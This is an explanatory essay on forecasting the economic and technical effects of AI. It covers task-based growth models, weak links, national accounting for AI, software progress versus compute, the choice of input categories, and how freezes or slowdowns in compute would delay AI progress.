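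Task models divide work into many tasks but usually group inputs into broad categories. In Jones and Tonetti's model, all capital is a single stock that firms can move freely between tasks, so a unit of capital can be a tractor or a chip. The elasticity of substitution is the same between any two tasks.

### A low estimate from a small group of tasks

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu uses tasks to estimate how much AI will raise American productivity in ten years. The calculation is

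productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic value. Businesses would find it profitable to use AI for only 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with writers and customer-service staff suggest that AI reduces the labour cost of a task by about 27%. Since labour accounts for a little over half of costs, the total cost of a task falls by 14.4%. The productivity gain over the decade is then 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%.

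The result is low mainly because the formula counts so few tasks. Even if AI did the 4.6% of tasks at no cost, the formula would give a gain of only 4.6%. If businesses used AI for all 19.9% of the exposed tasks, the gain would be 2.9% with the original cost saving. The 23% figure is also a weak basis for excluding the other exposed tasks, because it comes from a study of computer vision, and most of the exposed tasks involve language.

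Acemoglu also separates easy tasks from hard ones. As AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) explains, an easy task, such as transcribing a recording, has a clear measure of success and a simple link between actions and results. Diagnosing a cough or choosing whom to hire is hard because the right answer depends on context and may not become clear for a long time. AI would learn hard tasks mostly by imitating people, so Acemoglu expects smaller savings on them, which lowers the estimate to about 0.53%.

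Other economists have questioned these choices. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel, using different empirical assumptions, expect AI to add 0.7 percentage points to annual productivity growth, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The formula is a good approximation when costs fall slightly in a small part of the economy. It would be much less accurate if AI did most tasks, because such large changes would also alter how much each task matters.

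### Automation that climbs a ladder of difficulty

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh replace the fixed boundary between tasks with a range of complexity. As technology advances, machines can do ever more complex tasks. The long-run outcome depends on whether complexity has a limit. If it does, machines eventually do every task and wages collapse. If it doesn't, and enough of the work is very complex, people may always have enough to do and wages may rise forever.

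The two possibilities can look very similar at first. Suppose that each ten-fold increase in computing power automates a sixth of the original tasks in one economy and a sixth of the remaining tasks in another:

| Ten-fold increases in computing power | Tasks left for people, with a most complex task | Tasks left for people, with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 67% | 69% |
| 3 | 50% | 58% |
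| 6 | 0% | 33% |
| 12 | 0% | 11% |

After two ten-fold increases, a forecaster could hardly tell the two economies apart, even though one is a third of the way to full automation and the other will never reach it.

Korinek and Suh therefore present scenarios instead of a single forecast. In one, automation continues much as before, and in the others machines can do all human tasks within 20 years or within five. AI Frontiers reports that annual growth reaches 18% in the fastest scenarios, and calls this 25 times the 0.71% in the working-paper version of Acemoglu's study. But 0.71% is a gain over ten years, so the annual difference is about 250-fold. The two figures also measure different things, since 18% is total growth and 0.71% is an addition to productivity.

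The scenarios replace the assumption that most tasks will stay out of AI's reach with assumptions about how complex those tasks are. Nobody has measured the complexity of all human work on a scale that could be compared with computing power, so the scenarios don't show that Acemoglu is wrong about the next ten years. They are better suited to showing what would follow from rapid automation than to estimating how likely it is.

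### Weak links

Even if AI becomes extremely good at many tasks, the remaining ones may limit growth. Jones and Tonetti call these "weak links". They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3, so all tasks are essential. If AI made one part of the economy infinitely productive and left the rest unchanged, output would rise by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where s is that part's current share of costs. Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, at about 2% of the economy, and to cognitive work, which they assume accounts for half of labour income, or a third of the economy. The last row extends the formula to all human work.

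| What becomes infinitely productive | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2%) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (one third) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| All human work (two thirds) | 1.6 times | 3 times | 27 times |

(Jones and Tonetti give the gain for cognitive work at σ = 0.3 as 18%, but the formula gives 19%.)

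Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly range from 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as an upper limit for σ, because firms can also respond to prices by giving machines different tasks. They add that computers' share of income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, despite enormous growth in computing power. One would expect this fall if computing complements other work. But past computers could not do most of the work that people did alongside them, so the evidence is less informative about AI that can.

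The table keeps the set of automated tasks fixed. In Jones and Tonetti's fuller model, new ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks and produce more income to spend on research. In one simulation, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the pace seen in private business. Growth rises slowly to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

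The numbers are still changing. Version 0.4 of the paper, from March 2026, puts growth in the faster case at 9.6% in 2040. Jones's slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), from just over a month later, put it at 13.0%.

The slower future is also close to a threshold. In the version of the model where the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth explodes if

(0.5% + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ 3%

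is above 1. Here 0.5% is the assumed yearly improvement in people's productivity, and 3% is the initial growth of the economy. An automation rate of 1.7% and a σ of 0.3 give just under 1. With a σ of 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the result is 1.3. Growth could still take many decades to accelerate, but a modest change in the assumed relationship between tasks would reverse the long-run conclusion.

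### One stock of ideas

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti's model has only one stock of ideas. An idea for a better AI model and an idea for a better tractor add to the same total, which improves machines in every task. Better machines raise output, which increases research spending and produces more ideas. Since the model doesn't separate AI research from other research, it cannot represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular.

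Suppose AI research is 2% of all research and AI makes it ten times as productive. In a model with one stock, total research rises by 18%, and the benefit is spread evenly over all machines. With a separate stock of AI ideas, AI research becomes ten times as fast, which may improve AI enough to speed it up again. Jones and Tonetti also assume that research uses the same mix of goods as the rest of the economy. Many forecasters expect AI to automate research while schools and building sites still depend on people, but that can't happen under this assumption.

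Coey is right about what the model omits, but faster AI research alone does not remove the weak links. If AI improved without limit but still could not do physical work, the gain would remain 19% with a σ of 0.3. The objection matters most if better AI also learns to do the remaining tasks, or helps engineers build robots that can. Coey expects companies to direct research towards whichever tasks hold back production, because those tasks offer the largest rewards. The single stock also leaves this out, since its machines improve regardless of where the bottlenecks are.

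Forecasters also disagree about dates. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical human workers around 2030 and annual growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. Once people no longer do the tasks that limit production, the elasticity between human and machine tasks would stop mattering. This follows from Jones and Tonetti's own model, in which growth explodes after full automation. But the forecast depends on capable robots arriving, which Bayesian Investor infers mainly from trends in AI benchmarks and early demonstrations of dexterity. Bayesian Investor also expects other weak links after 2030, such as energy, which a model with only capital and labour does not represent separately.

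### Other ways to divide the inputs

Some researchers would replace capital and labour with other categories. Jakub Growiec's *Accelerating Economic Growth* (2022) divides the inputs into hardware and software. Hardware carries out physical actions and includes machines and human muscles. Software provides the instructions and includes human thinking and computer programs. People and machines can replace each other within each category, but the two categories are complements, because instructions produce nothing until someone or something carries them out. A factory worker contributes to both categories, as does a robot controlled by AI.

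Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, draw a similar line between an intelligence sector and a physical sector. They argue that economists usually treat AI as ordinary capital and so predict slow change, while computer scientists extend scaling laws to the whole economy and predict explosive growth. Both overlook that AI can grow much faster than physical capital. A simplified version with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5 is

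output = 2 ÷ (1/physical + 1/intelligence)

If intelligence grows 100-fold and the physical sector stays the same, output rises to 1.98 times its original level. Without growth in the physical sector, output can never more than double, however much intelligence grows. If the physical sector also doubles, output reaches 3.9 times the original level. So a forecast based on this division depends mostly on how fast companies can build robots, factories and power plants, and on whether better AI speeds up that work.

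The division also changes the forecast for wages. The price of AI falls faster than the price of physical capital, so in Kording and Marinescu's model AI takes over intelligence tasks first and pushes people towards physical work. In their baseline simulation, wages rise at first, because automation increases output, and later fall. A forecaster with a single category for labour would miss this movement of workers between sectors.

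In *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), Steven Byrnes thinks the words "labor" and "capital" themselves obscure how future AI could combine important properties of both. He considers machines that could do whatever ambitious adults can, including starting companies, doing research and learning new jobs. Economists would call these machines capital because they are not human, but people associate that word with things that need someone to decide how to use them. These machines could find new uses for themselves, as workers and entrepreneurs do, and factories could make more of them, as with other capital.

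Economists have a good reply, at least about their models. Jones and Tonetti explicitly allow machines to take over every task. Labour then drops out of the production function, and output is capital multiplied by its productivity. In their terms, "capital" can include everything that Byrnes describes. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues similarly find in *Is Software Eating the World?* (2026) that existing models can accommodate the main effects of AI, and they see measurement as the harder problem.

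Full automation doesn't guarantee very fast growth, however. When capital is the only input and its productivity is constant, the growth rate is

growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of output, that capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and that 5% of capital wears out each year. With these values, growth is 0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 3% a year. For growth to reach 18% at the same rate of investment, each unit of capital would have to produce 1.15 units of output a year, almost three times the 0.4 assumed here. In Jones and Tonetti's fully automated case, growth keeps accelerating because machines also keep improving.

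Byrnes's argument is therefore most useful as a warning about the numbers forecasters put into their models. A forecaster who assumes that future AI will be about as productive as today's buildings and machines will predict ordinary growth, even in a model where AI does everything. But an economy whose machines can do any job may still run short of inputs that factories can't make. Korinek and Suh find that such shortages can slow growth and make the fall in wages worse.

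### How national accounts record AI

National statistics have no separate input for AI. The latest international standard for national accounts, from 2025, classifies AI as a type of software and recognises data as an asset. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, explain that the standard values data at its production cost. This is practical, but data may become far more valuable as models improve, while its cost stays the same. Valuing data by the models' success would bring back the circularity that Denison criticised.

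Bontadini and colleagues treat AI as a combination of software, data and compute. Statisticians already have categories for all three, but cloud services make it hard to see who uses them. Suppose two hospitals use the same AI system. One buys the software and servers, which statisticians record as investment. The other pays a cloud company for access, which they record as a running cost, like electricity. The cloud company's servers still count as capital, but in the cloud company's industry. A forecaster who compares industries would conclude that the second hospital has hardly any AI capital.

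The same figures can also mix two kinds of replacement. Hospitals may use AI in place of staff, and AI companies may use it in place of programmers who develop AI. Both can raise capital's share of national income, but only the first shows that AI is spreading through the economy. Bontadini and colleagues warn that a few leading companies account for most of the investment, so an elasticity estimated from national totals may mainly describe those companies.

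Some uses of AI barely appear in the data. In 2025 figures cited by Coyle and Poquiz, about 15.5 million of OpenAI's estimated 400 million weekly users paid for its standard service. Companies also get AI as part of office software or search engines, and surveys usually record whether a business uses AI but not how much. Growth accounts that include only capital and labour may count any gains from these uses in the residual.

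### Three growth rates for the same industry

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates the growth of AI in the United States directly. It uses data on electricity and chips to work out how many hours AI chips ran, multiplies those hours by rental prices to get spending, and then adjusts for the falling cost of a given level of performance.

| Measure of American AI in 2024 and 2025 | Growth per year |
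|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | 2.4-fold |
| Chip capacity | 3.1-fold |
| Output adjusted for efficiency | 24-fold |

Chip capacity grew faster than spending because newer chips do more work per dollar. The much larger jump to 24-fold comes from software. For training, Korinek and McKelvey multiply the growth in chip capacity by Ho and colleagues' estimate of about three-fold software progress a year to get roughly nine-fold growth. For inference, they find that the price of text from the cheapest model with a given test score fell 35-fold a year. But answers became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the effective price fell 16-fold. Spending grew 2.4-fold, so inference output grew about 39-fold.

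The 24-fold figure is the plain average of nine-fold for training and 39-fold for inference, because Korinek and McKelvey assume that each uses half of the chips. This average values both at prices from the start of each year. At end-of-year prices, when inference is much cheaper relative to training, the same data give about 14-fold growth. The inference figure is also a catch-up rate, so it probably overstates progress at the frontier.

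A bigger problem is that efficiency may grow much faster than usefulness. The blog Conversable Economist points out that users may value each gain in speed and power less than the last, so 20 times as much output might not be worth 20 times as much to them. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge this uncertainty. They calculate that the improvement would have added two percentage points to American growth in 2024 and four in 2025 if all of it had passed into final goods and services, and they regard these figures as upper limits.

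The choice of measure can change a forecast more than the choice between capital and labour. Korinek and McKelvey put spending on AI computing in 2025 at $219 billion, roughly 0.7% of the American economy and about 2% of capital's share of income. The next table starts with AI at 2% of its group, as in the first example, and shows output after three years if only AI grows.

| Growth of AI per year | AI replaces other capital | AI replaces human work | AI complements human work |
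|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold (spending) | 1.08 times | 1.16 times | 1.01 times |
| 3.1-fold (chip capacity) | 1.17 times | 1.34 times | 1.01 times |
| 24-fold (adjusted for efficiency) | 7 times | 39 times | 1.01 times |

If AI complements human work, it hardly matters which measure the forecaster uses. If AI replaces human work, the measure decides almost everything.

Recent history counts against the most extreme combination, in which AI inputs are adjusted for efficiency and replace human work one for one. AI spending in 2023 was $37 billion, or about 0.2% of labour's share of income. If AI had replaced human work one for one and grown 24-fold in each of the next two years, American output would have risen by about 65% by 2025, but it grew at a moderate pace. A forecaster can still use the efficiency-adjusted figures, but only with a formula in which the value of additional AI falls quickly,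 at least for the kinds of AI in use during those years.

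## Deciding how many categories the evidence can support

Finer categories would have improved several of the forecasts above. But each new category adds another quantity to estimate, and forecasters of AI often have too little data to estimate it. In that case, a coarse model that is slightly wrong can predict better than a detailed one whose numbers are mostly guesses.

### The case for few categories

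Each pair of inputs may have its own elasticity of substitution, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of inputs. Two inputs form one pair, but six form fifteen. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations from which to estimate a single elasticity.

Combining categories can reduce random error by more than it distorts the result. Suppose a forecaster estimates yearly progress for two kinds of software, and each estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 20 percentage points. Averaging the two lowers the standard error to about 14 points. If the true rates are 30% and 40%, using the average for both adds an error of 5 points, so the typical total error is √(14² + 5²), or about 15 points, which is still better than 20. If the true rates are 20% and 80%, using the average adds an error of 30 points and the typical total error rises to 33, so the forecaster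 should keep the estimates separate. For two equally noisy estimates, averaging works better whenever the true rates differ by less than about 1.4 standard errors.

The effects of inputs that have grown together are especially hard to separate. If the date and the logarithm of training compute have a correlation of 0.95 across the models in a dataset, the standard error of each one's effect is 3.2 times as large as it would be without the correlation. At 0.99 it is seven times as large, and the forecaster would need 50 times as many models to offset the loss of precision. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their data on language models, where developers introduced better methods and larger training runs at the same time. The estimate of the combined effect can still be precise, and it is enough for a forecast as long as both inputs keep growing as before.

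Dividing the data can be just as harmful. When Ho and colleagues used only the 127 non-Transformer models in their sample, their estimate of how long software takes to halve the compute needed hardly changed, from 8.4 to 8.8 months. But the 95% interval, which had been 4.5 to 14.3 months, widened to between −30.6 and 34.8 months, and a negative halving time would mean that software had become worse.

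Some categories have no data from which to estimate them. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending on research inference, so a forecaster who makes it a separate category must guess its size, and that guess may determine the result.

### Forecasting without inputs

The coarsest approach leaves out inputs and extends the trend in the output. The best-known example uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

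This method needs only one growth rate, and anyone can check its forecasts later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. With a seven-month doubling time, the best model a year later should have reached about 3.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. The trend continued upwards, but the forecast was too low by a factor of more than three. A doubling time of four months, which is closer to later estimates, would have given eight hours.

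METR's record has since become harder to use. In spring 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Later models may have continued the trend, sped it up or fallen below it, but we could not tell which from this measure.

A forecaster who leaves out inputs and simply extends the trend still assumes that whatever drove it will keep growing at the same pace. In the earlier example, where growth in compute slows from four-fold to two-fold a year and software eventually slows with it, effective compute grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale. If each doubling of the horizon requires the same proportional increase in effective compute, the doubling time would rise from four months to eight. The horizon would then grow about 23-fold in three years instead of the 512-fold predicted by the old trend,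 and the forecaster could not have foreseen this from past horizons alone.

### What Ho and colleagues' tests could detect

A more detailed model is worth using if it predicts better. Ho and colleagues tested this by fitting about 90 versions of their scaling law, leaving out one language model at a time and checking how well a fit to the rest predicted it. The table gives the lowest average squared error for some of the formulas.

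| How the formula represents progress | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Steady gains in the use of both parameters and data (chosen formula) | 0.0486 |
| The same, plus changing scaling exponents | 0.0486 |
| Steady gains in the use of data only | 0.0487 |
| Steady gains in the use of parameters only | 0.0493 |
| Changing scaling exponents only | 0.0630 |
| No software progress | 0.0631 |
| Steady gains, with parameters and data merged into total compute | 0.72 |

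If the exponents changed, software progress would depend on scale. Ho and colleagues judged this effect negligible because the exponents hardly changed in the fitted formulas, and because changing exponents alone predicted no better than assuming no progress. But the first two rows are practically tied, so the test is not a strong reason to rule out a mixture of steady gains and changing exponents. In later experiments, Gundlach and colleagues could vary method and scale separately, and they found that progress did depend on scale.

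The evidence also could not show whether developers had learned to use parameters or training data more efficiently, since either explanation predicts almost as well as both together. However, it clearly supported dividing compute into parameters and training data. A formula that uses only total compute treats a model with one parameter and 10^24 tokens (pieces of text) as equal to one with a trillion of each. The ratio of parameters to training data varied by a factor of more than 100,000 in the sample, which gave the test plenty of information about this division. The size of the compute-only formula's error may overstate how much the division helps, because that formula also has an unsuitable shape. Its fitted exponent implies that ten times more compute removes only about 1% of the loss that training can reduce.

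### A clear trend and an unclear cause

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* shows the same difficulty in a randomised experiment that assigned professionals one of 13 language models or none. The time they spent on a task fell by about 8% for each year later that a model was released (p ≈ 0.04). Ten times more training compute was associated with a 6% reduction, but this estimate is much less certain (p = 0.31), with a 95% interval from a 16% reduction to a 6% increase.

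The study puts compute's share of the yearly gain at 56%. Even if its figure for the yearly gain were exactly right, this interval would allow that share to be anywhere from about −50% to 170%.

The two estimates also come from different groups of people. The trend estimate uses 470 participants, including people without AI, whom the study treats as if they had a model from November 2022. The compute estimate uses only the 316 who had AI. Part of the trend may therefore be the benefit of having any model, and subtracting one estimate from the other attributes that benefit to algorithms. Estimating both effects together, from the same people, would avoid this.

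The evidence doesn't support separate trends for different kinds of task either. The study reports "two distinct scaling laws", with task time falling by 10.7% a year on analytical tasks and 4.8% on tasks that require several steps with outside tools. Only the first trend is statistically significant, and the difference between the two is not (p is about 0.4, calculated from the published standard errors). When the study also accounts for participants' backgrounds, the trends are almost the same, at 10.5% and 9.6%. The experiment does support dividing the tasks when measuring the effect of having AI at all, which raised total earnings per minute significantly more on analytical tasks than on the others.

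### Why a failed test does not justify merging

A test can miss a real difference when the data are too few, too noisy or too similar. If ten times more compute really reduced task time by 6%, a repeat of the experiment with the same precision would find a significant effect only about 18% of the time. Raising this to 80% would take roughly seven times as many AI users. Even that might not be enough, because compute differs only between models, and the additional users would still be spread across only 13 models.

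Another result from the experiment suggests that more compute does improve the models. When models did the analytical tasks alone, ten times more compute raised their grades by about half a point on a seven-point scale (p < 0.01). The grades of people who used the models did not rise with compute. A forecaster who looked only at the grades of people using the models might conclude that compute had stopped improving the models.

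A narrow range of data can also hide an effect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.55 between the computing budget an AI coding agent used in a run and the run's score. Among runs that used more than three-quarters of the budget, the correlation falls to 0.12 and is no longer distinguishable from zero. An effect is harder to see among runs that all used similar amounts of compute, so the paper does not treat the fall as evidence of diminishing returns, although they remain possible.

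The interval is more informative than the result of a significance test. If it includes only differences too small to affect the forecast, merging the categories is safe. If it includes large differences, the forecaster can still use a single category for convenience, but should show how the forecast would change if the difference were real.

### A procedure for dividing a category

Which differences between inputs matter depends on the decision the forecast will inform. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* forecasts that language models will raise American productivity by about 20% over ten years, and its calculation does not use the division between compute and algorithms. The calculation starts from the 81% gain in earnings per minute from AI in the experiment and extends the 8% yearly trend to the middle of the decade, when the gain would be 175%. Multiplying this by the share of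 tasks exposed to AI and labour's share of costs gives 1.751 × 0.199 × 0.57 = 19.9%.

Training compute grew about six-fold a year across the models in the study, and the forecast assumes that whatever it contributed will continue. A government deciding whether to approve more data centres needs compute separated from the other inputs, because it wants to know what would happen with less compute. The separation is unnecessary if the government expects recent trends to continue. The forecaster should therefore ask whether the mix within each category is likely to change over the forecast period.

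The next table shows how much this matters by applying the study's formula to three possible explanations of the trend. It assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace when compute stops growing.

| Share of the yearly gain due to compute | Ten-year gain if compute keeps growing | Ten-year gain if compute stops growing now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| A little over half (the study's estimate) | 20% | 13% |
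| All | 20% | 9% |

The experiment can't reliably distinguish these cases, so the best forecast for a world with less compute is a range from 9% to 20%, before counting any other uncertainty.

Categories are most worth splitting when their members have different growth rates, limits or owners. In the earlier examples, research inference has recently grown much faster than experimental compute, chip utilisation has a fixed limit, and a company can keep its training data private. There is little reason to separate two kinds of chip if the same companies own both and expand them at the same rate, even if the chips are technically very different.

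After splitting a category, the forecaster has to refit the whole model, because the old estimates depend on the old categories. For instance, if the forecaster now counts better chip utilisation as training compute instead of software, the software factor must fall.

The next step is to check whether the new formula predicts better, preferably on years that the forecaster did not use to fit it. The tests by Ho and colleagues left out single AI models, so the formula could still be fitted to others from the same year, which isn't possible when forecasting the future. A stricter test would fit each formula to AI models released before 2021 and compare its predictions for 2021 to 2023. It should also include a simple trend without inputs, because if a detailed formula can't predict better than the trend, the evidence doesn't yet support its extra categories.

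Even this test can be inconclusive if all inputs kept growing at their old rates during the held-out years. Years in which one input slowed or sped up are more useful. The period since 2024 may be a good test because, as Anson Ho has suggested, capabilities continued to improve while training compute grew little. Small datasets also make testing harder because they leave few observations to hold out.

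When several groupings predict about equally well, the forecaster should report results from all of them. Ho and colleagues did this for their ten best versions. The median halving time barely changed, from 8.4 to 7.8 months, but the 95% interval widened to 1.5–17.6 months. Software progress would be 256-fold a year at the fast end of this interval, compared with about six-fold at the fast end of the interval from the preferred version alone.

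### Experiments that would separate the inputs

Better statistics can't recover information missing from the historical record. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill therefore proposed in 2025 that researchers vary the inputs deliberately. One experiment would randomly assign different compute budgets to research teams and compare the improvements they find. If teams with a tenth of the compute did almost as well, a shortage of compute would limit research only weakly. If their progress fell by nearly as much as their budgets, experimental compute would need its own category in any forecast where labour and compute grow at different rates.

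The compute budgets have to be assigned at random. *Identical Runs, Different Results* found that runs using more compute scored higher even when the agent and model were the same, but this may be because an agent keeps going when its search is going well. Forcing an unsuccessful run to use more compute might not help it.

AI agents make controlled experiments of this kind much cheaper. In *TasteVal* (2026), an AI system decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes the code. Each run gets 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip and up to 120 hours in total. Comparing systems across several randomly assigned budgets would show the extent to which better judgement can make up for less compute, at least in small experiments.

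Ho and Whitfill also propose measuring how much software progress comes from data. Researchers could train old and new designs on both old and new datasets, using the same compute each time. If new data brought most of the gain, the forecast would depend on how long developers can keep finding or making better data, and Ho and Whitfill would consider a software-driven explosion less likely. If new data helped new designs much more than old ones, forecasters would have to keep data and design in one category or add a term for their interaction to the formula.

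*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained models of the same size on equal amounts of text from three datasets. The models' average scores on ten tests were 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2. This 6.9-point spread is larger than the gain from the change in network design that the paper studies, which is good evidence that data quality matters at a fixed amount of compute. But all three datasets are modern, so the comparison does not show how much of the progress over the years came from data.

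The answer may also depend on the measure of performance. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes models with a billion parameters trained on low-, medium- and high-quality text. Higher-quality text substantially improved their benchmark scores, but the medium-quality text gave the lowest loss on held-out text. A forecaster using loss would rank the datasets differently from one using benchmarks, so an experiment on data should report both.

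Ho and Whitfill also want to know whether methods found in small training runs work in large ones. If the savings grow with scale, a single software factor is not enough. The small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues offer some evidence, but larger runs might have to use lower-quality text to get enough data, which would make small experiments a poor guide. Only a few companies can afford to test this at the largest scale.

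### What laboratories could reveal

Laboratories could answer some of these questions from their own records. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, which would help to separate software progress from growth in compute;
- staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately;
- spending on experiments and on research inference, by field and over time;
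- total research spending, together with a price index that reflects both falling compute prices and wages.

The spending figures would provide the weights for combining inputs. If research inference were 1% of spending, even very rapid growth would add little to total research effort for now, so a forecaster could leave it in a broader category. If it were 20%, leaving it there would be a serious mistake.

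Records alone would not show how easily labour replaces compute, because laboratories choose both together. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of each, which would be expensive, or reducing the cost by using AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

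The answer about doubling both inputs would show whether research has diminishing returns. Returns would be diminishing if, for example, progress became only 1.4 times as fast. The answers about doubling labour or compute alone would show which input is scarcer and whether more of one helps without more of the other. If managers expected almost no gain from doubling either input alone, but a large gain from doubling both, labour and compute would be strong complements.

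The survey would be less useful for predicting what happens when AI multiplies research labour. In the table, progress follows the CES function from the earlier section, with equal weights for labour and compute, and is assumed to double when both inputs double.

| Elasticity of substitution | Progress with twice the researchers | Progress with 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 times | 1 time |
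| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 1.46 times | 30 times |

Managers could probably tell the first row from the others, but no one can judge reliably whether twice the staff would bring 33% or 46% more progress. Asking about a hundred-fold increase would separate the cases much better, but no manager has ever seen one. An experiment with AI agents could vary labour that much, though its results would apply only to agents with current abilities and to research small enough to repeat many times.

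## Checking safety conclusions against other categories

A forecaster who can't tell which grouping is right can still check whether a different one would change the decision. This check matters for safety policy, which often depends on the least certain numbers in a forecast, such as how fast software would improve without more compute.

### A freeze on compute

Suppose governments stop the growth of AI compute for three years, while developers keep training models and doing research on their existing chips. Before the freeze, training compute grew 4-fold a year and software improved 3-fold, as in the twelve-fold forecast. If software keeps improving 3-fold a year, effective compute still grows 27-fold during the freeze. If software progress slows to 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows only about 3.4-fold.

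*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, uses the research equation introduced earlier, dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β), but measures research effort R by experimental compute alone. If experimental compute stops growing, the growth rate of software gradually falls towards zero. With β = 1, for example, software efficiency rises by the same absolute amount every year. If it was initially growing 3-fold a year, it would reach 4.3 times its starting level over the three years, and by the end would be growing only 1.3-fold a year.

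The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest an even smaller gain. At a fixed 10^16 FLOP, new methods reduced the compute needed about 20-fold in eleven years, or 1.3-fold a year. But AI agents might speed up research during the freeze. The last column of the table shows how long the same growth would take at the old rate of 12-fold a year.

| Software progress during the freeze | Growth in effective compute | Equivalent time without a freeze |
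|---|---|---|
| Speeds up to 10-fold a year | 1,000-fold | 33 months |
| Continues at 3-fold a year | 27-fold | 16 months |
| Depends on experimental compute, with β = 1 | 4.3-fold | 7 months |
| Slows to 1.5-fold a year | 3.4-fold | 6 months |
| Matches past gains at a fixed 10^16 FLOP | 2.3-fold | 4 months |
| Stops | None | 0 months |

The freeze would therefore delay AI by three months to three years. Nearly all of this range depends on what would happen to software, which cannot be inferred from past data because compute was growing throughout.

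The effect also depends on which compute the governments limit. In the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, training compute raises capability directly, while experimental compute raises it by improving software. They cite an estimate for OpenAI that 1% more experimental compute eventually makes software 0.95% more efficient. If both kinds of compute had been growing equally fast, a cap on training runs alone would remove only about half of the growth in capability (1 ÷ 1.95). The cap would have a larger effect if many new methods needed large training runs to be useful.

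Cutting compute is different from stopping its growth. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* points out that a better algorithm improves a model only when someone uses compute to train with it. With a tenth of the chips, a three-month training run would take two and a half years. A company that loses nine-tenths of its compute may therefore need longer to make up the loss than the roughly two years implied by software improving 3-fold a year.

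### Slower growth in compute

Compute growth may slow even without new laws. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a lab investing up to $1 billion can buy enough chips within about half a year. At $10–30 billion, it must wait two to three years for a very large data centre or power plant, and at $300 billion it needs a new chip factory, which takes four to five years.

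Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon. They observe that the horizon and OpenAI's research and training compute both grew at steady rates until 2025. If the ratio of training to experimental compute also stays constant, their model implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would halve the horizon's.

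They then apply this rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than under the simple trend. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate.

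As a test, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training method stays the same. Horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared. However, they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute. If that flattening is real, the delay to week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

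The main model has no input for research labour, so it cannot produce a self-sustaining acceleration. A version that includes human researchers gives almost the same result, with horizon growth falling by about 45% when compute growth halves. But it assumes that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. If AI agents also count as labour, total labour grows ten-fold a year, and compute grew four-fold a year before its growth halved, the same formula predicts that the horizon will grow about 12% faster than before.

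That formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so it probably exaggerates what agents could do if experiments are a serious bottleneck. Even so, a forecast of long delays clearly depends on whether agents count as research labour. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR takes a middle position. It expects limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss. It also expects that substantial automation of AI research is likely once horizons reach tens of hours.

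### Agreements to hold back

Companies or countries could also agree to slow down. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants third-party evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety. An agreement between rival countries would also have to deter secret development.

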